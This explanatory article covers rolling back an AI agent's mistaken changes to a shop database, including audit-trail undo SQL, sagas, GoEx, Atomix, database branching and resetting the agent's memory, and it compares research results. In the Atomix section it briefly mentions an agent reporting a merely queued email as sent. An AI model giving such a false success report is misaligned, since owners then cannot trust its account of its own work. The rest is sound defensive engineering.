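Suppose the shop has not yet added the rule that stops an agent from archiving a customer who has orders. The agent mistakes record 4127 for Ana's duplicate, and a clerk later corrects the address on one of the orders.

| Time | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Agent | Customer 4127: "active" to "archived", version 7 to 8 |
| 10:42:08 | Agent | 12 orders: moved from customer 4127 to 4172 |
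| 10:42:09 | Agent | Email to Ana: account 4127 is closed |
| 11:15:30 | Clerk | Order 8806: house number 12 to 21 |

The owner notices at noon. They could restore a 10:40 snapshot (a saved copy of the whole database) or reverse each of the agent's changes using the old values in the audit trail.

| | Restore the snapshot | Reverse the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 4127 | Active again | Active again |
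| The 12 orders | Back with 4127 | Back with 4127 |
| The clerk's correction | Lost | Kept |
| Audit stamps since 10:40 | Lost, if the history tables are in the same database | Kept |
| The email | Still in Ana's inbox | Still in Ana's inbox |

After restoring the snapshot, the shop would send order 8806 to the wrong house. It would also lose every sale since 10:40 and probably the evidence of what the agent did. A snapshot is still useful if the shop has no audit stamps, because staff can restore it as a separate database and copy back only the values the agent changed.

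With stamps, the shop's tool can build the reversal itself. This version assumes that the orders table has its own history table, filled by the same kind of trigger as the customer table's:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders AS o
SET customer_id = (h.old_row->>'customer_id')::int,
    version = o.version + 1
FROM order_history AS h
WHERE h.request_ref = 'r-5531'
  AND h.record_id = o.id
  AND o.customer_id = (h.new_row->>'customer_id')::int;

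UPDATE customers
SET status = 'active', archived_at = NULL,
    purge_after = NULL, version = 9
WHERE id = 4127 AND status = 'archived' AND version = 8;

COMMIT;
```

The tool should commit only if the first command changes 12 rows and the second changes one. The clerk's correction survives because the commands write only to fields that the agent changed. If someone has since moved one of the orders to a third customer, the last condition of the first command excludes that order. The command then changes only 11 rows, so the tool cancels the reversal and flags it for staff to review.

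The undo commands run in the opposite order to the agent's changes. This matters most when an agent has changed the same field twice. Suppose it changed a phone number from A to B and then from B to C. Undoing the later change first restores B and then A, the original number, but undoing the earlier change first restores A and then B, which leaves the wrong number in place. To undo both changes, the tool has to go through the stamps one at a time, starting with the latest.

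*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test for later edits. NaSh is a design for a command line that accepts requests in ordinary language and keeps the old version of every file it changes. A user can undo one operation and keep the later ones, and the system compares version numbers to find files that someone has edited since. In the shop, this test would flag order 8806, because the clerk edited it after the agent moved it, which raised its version number again.

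The warning may matter even though the clerk and the agent changed different fields. The clerk may have changed the address only because the order appeared under 4172, and copied the address from that record. The correction would then depend on the agent's mistake, and comparing values would not reveal it. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies are hard to detect. The tool can reverse the move but should list order 8806 for the clerk to check.

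### What remains because of the email

The shop still has to email Ana a correction, and it should do so last, because the email needs to describe the restored account. Undoing the agent's actions in strict reverse order would send the correction first, since the original email was the agent's final action. As with any email, the owner should approve the text before the shop sends it.

Someone also has to find out what Ana did in the meantime. Ana may have opened a third account, or placed an order under 4172, the only record that was still active. The reversal would leave that order under 4172 because the agent never changed it. If the agent had emailed a stranger by mistake, the shop might also have to report a data breach, and a correction would help little.

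### From sagas to deadlines for undoing

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described compensation as a formal method for handling jobs too long for an ordinary database transaction. A transaction completes either all of its steps or none, but it may have to lock the records it changes until it ends, so an hour-long job could keep everyone else who needs those records waiting.

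Their solution, the saga, divides the job into short transactions T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub>, each of which takes effect immediately, and gives each one a compensation C. If the job fails after step j, the full sequence is

T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>

The drawback is that other people can see and edit the data between steps, which is how the clerk was able to edit an order that the agent had already moved.

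A programmer normally writes a saga's compensations in advance. An agent may combine tools in ways nobody planned for, so *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the model write the compensations. GoEx is a program that runs a model's actions and lets a person check the results afterwards. For databases, either the model writes a reverse command for each action, or GoEx holds the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the result.

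Keeping the transaction open guarantees a clean reversal, but other users may have to wait. An undo command written by the model avoids the wait but may be wrong. GoEx first tests the command in a separate container, on a small database that the model also generates. If the agent doesn't account for the effect of archiving 4127 on orders, the test database may contain no orders, and an incomplete undo command would pass. The shop's audit trail is safer because the reversal uses values that the database saved when the changes were made.

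Patil and colleagues accept that a sent email cannot be undone. They instead limit the possible damage in advance, for example by letting a model read email but not send it.

Many actions are reversible only for a while. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that every outside service should return an "undo context" with its response, stating how to reverse the action and by when. When one service calls others, it passes on the earliest deadline:

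d = min(d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub>, …, d<sub>n</sub>)

If staff can restore an archived customer until 31 December but a courier accepts cancellations only until 17:00 today, the owner has until 17:00 today to undo the whole request, and can undo only part of it after that. This is a proposal for future services, so for now the shop would have to enter most of the deadlines itself.

STRATUS applies undo to agents that deal with faults in computer systems. According to *POLAR*, STRATUS divides the repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. Whether a transaction stands or the undo agent reverses it depends on a measure of the problem's severity. This suits work in which software can measure whether things got worse, but such a measure would probably not detect that an agent had archived the wrong customer.

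### Atomix: holding back what nobody can undo

A saga compensates for an email after sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the email back until the rest of the work is ready to become final. Every tool call passes through an adapter, a small piece of code that identifies the records involved and classifies the call's effect.

| Class of effect | When the agent makes the call | If the work goes ahead | If the software cancels the work |
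|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a database write | Atomix runs it at once | The change stands | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

When Atomix holds an email, the agent receives a message that the email is queued. If the agent then tells the owner that it has sent the email, it is reporting a false success, so it should give the quoted report after the commit.

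A group of actions that must stand or fall together forms a transaction. Once the agent's calls have finished, the surrounding software seals the transaction, and Atomix accepts no further reads or writes for it. The transaction T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T has read or changed

Here e(T) is transaction T's place in a numbered sequence. A record's frontier reaches a given number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches the record has finished.

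Suppose the shop's clean-up is transaction 12, and transaction 11, run by another agent, is adding an order to customer 4172. The frontier for 4172 cannot reach 12 until transaction 11 has finished, so the clean-up waits and its email stays in the queue. When transaction 11 commits, Atomix finds that 4172 has changed since the clean-up read it, so it cancels the clean-up and restarts it with the new data. Transactions on unrelated customers do not wait.

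Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with simplified versions of older methods. They ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or half-finished changes. In a second experiment, they cancelled the work 500 times, for five reasons, and counted the emails that went out anyway.

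| Method | Clean success with 30% faults | Emails sent despite cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the saved workflow and run it again | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Saga: compensate afterwards | 7% | 400 of 500 |
| Try-confirm-cancel: reserve first, then confirm | 3% | 0 of 500 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 0 of 500 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 of 500 |

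Two other alternatives in the first experiment reached 3% and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay differ by one task out of 30, which is a statistical tie, and a larger comparison with fewer faults was also a tie. The two methods differ more clearly on emails, because replaying a workflow can send a message again. Every method delivered all 500 intended emails, so Atomix did not achieve its zero by blocking everything.

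The 30% fault rate is a stress test, so its results are a weak guide to everyday operation. When about 12% of calls failed and the faults came in bursts of three, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and an agent with no protection in 60%. Try-confirm-cancel and the locking method also let no cancelled email through, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The result for emails depends on the mail tool being classified correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified it, 300 of the 500 cancelled emails were still sent. The adapter also has to name every record a call touches. When the record names were too narrow, 66 of 200 test runs ended in conflicting changes. The shop's owner should therefore check each tool's class before connecting it, and treat an unknown tool as irreversible.

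Atomix would not have prevented the mistake with customer 4127 by itself, because it does not check whether the agent chose the right record. The archive and the moves would have succeeded, and Atomix would have released the email. But it can run a check that the shop chooses just before the commit. If the shop sets a postcondition that 4127 must still be active with 12 orders, the check fails, and Atomix reverses the database changes and discards the email, so Ana is not notified.

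Atomix leaves two gaps. It tracks only the calls that pass through its adapters, so it does not detect a clerk's edit on the admin page, and the database still needs its own version checks. Also, if a transaction includes both a refund and an email, Atomix has to release them one after the other, so the second may fail after the first has gone through. No software outside the two services can rule this out.

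### Letting the agent work on a branch

An agent can also stage changes on a database branch instead of in a list of proposals. A branch is a separate, writable version of the whole database that shares unchanged data with the original, so creating one need not require copying everything. If the agent uses a branch to archive 4127 and move the orders, the owner can spot the mistake in a list of 13 changed rows and delete the branch.

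At the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives no absolute numbers and does not specify whether the comparison is per user or in total.

Merging is harder than branching because people keep editing the live data after the branch is made. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the branch and the live table with the version both started from. If only one side changed a row, the merge keeps that change. Replacing the live table with the branch would discard everyone else's edits, as restoring a snapshot would.

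If both sides changed the same row in different ways, Git4Data reports a conflict, even when they edited different columns. Suppose the agent moved order 8806 on the branch while the clerk corrected its address in the live table. The shop can choose one of three rules:

| Rule | Result for order 8806 |
|---|---|
| `FAIL` | The whole merge stops |
| `SKIP` | The clerk's address stays, but the order does not move |
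| `ACCEPT` | The order moves, but the clerk's correction is lost |

`FAIL` is the best choice for the shop, since the other two silently drop half of the intended result.

A merge can also go wrong without a conflict. Suppose the agent correctly archives customer 4172 on a branch because it has no orders, and Ana places an order under 4172 before the merge. The two changes affect different rows in different tables, so Git4Data combines them, and the shop ends up with an archived customer who has an open order. Gou and colleagues list such cases as an unsolved problem. The shop can catch this case by running its postcondition again after the merge.

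Speed is another limit when agents create hundreds of branches. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on five kinds of work, with two hours for each, and no system completed all five.

| System | Software development | Tracing a failure | Data cleaning | Tree search | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Neon | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
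| TigerData | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Xata | No | No | No | No | No |
| PostgreSQL, copied files | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PostgreSQL, transactions | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The tree search explores many sequences of decisions, and the simulation starts 1,000 branches at once. Ang and colleagues found that the two most complete systems had opposite weaknesses. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes built up.

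Gou and colleagues report that Git4Data finished all five kinds of work. The simulation with 1,000 agents took 400 seconds, and the other four took between 36 and 208 seconds. Dolt did not finish that simulation within two hours on the same machine.

However, they ran those four with 5 agents taking 20 steps each, whereas the original tree search has 10 agents taking 100 steps each, ten times as many steps in total. Dolt also finished their version of the tree search, in under seven minutes, so the task was evidently easier, although their database was much larger. Git4Data probably removes the obstacle to running many branches at once, but nobody has yet shown it completing the benchmark at its original settings.

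The shop needs one branch with 13 changed rows, which is far below these limits. The harder problem is that a branch covers only the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single web request that changes the database, starts background jobs, calls outside services and writes files. If the archive tool emails Ana as soon as the agent calls it, the email goes out even when the agent is working on a branch. The shop has to turn off such messages on branches or hold them until after the merge.

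### What the agent should forget after a reversal

Little research on agents covers rollback. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, examined 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 (6%) included any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's memory or a half-finished workflow, and Ding and colleagues consider reversing outside effects rarer still. Most of the survey concerns memory, so the count reflects what researchers study and doesn't show how many commercial products can undo changes.

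Undoing changes to the data, even perfectly, does not remove outdated results from the agent's conversation. After the owner undoes the changes to Ana's records, the conversation still contains "4172 has 12 orders", which was true at 10:43 but is no longer true. If the owner now asks the agent to finish the job, the agent may trust the old result and archive 4127 a second time.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores both the environment and the agent's conversation to an earlier point. The agent keeps only the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of why the last one failed. Any observation that depended on an undone action becomes a historical note that the agent has to check again. Across three benchmarks and several models, the system raised average success rates by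 up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

For the shop's agent, the division would look like this:

| What the agent learned | After the reversal |
|---|---|
| 4127 is archived | Drop it and read the record again |
| 4172 has 12 orders | Drop it and count again |
| Order 8806 goes to house number 12 | Read it again, because the clerk has changed it |
| Two customers are called Ana Ruiz, so compare their orders first | Keep it |
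| Ana has received an email about account 4127 | Keep it |

The last line needs special care. Zhai and colleagues point out that software can always shorten an agent's conversation to an earlier point but can only partly restore the world. If the shop cut the conversation back to 10:41, the agent would lose its false beliefs about the orders, but it would also forget that Ana has already received an email. It could then archive the right record and write to her as if for the first time. The gateway should therefore keep its own list of irreversible effects and add it to the agent's conversation after every rollback.
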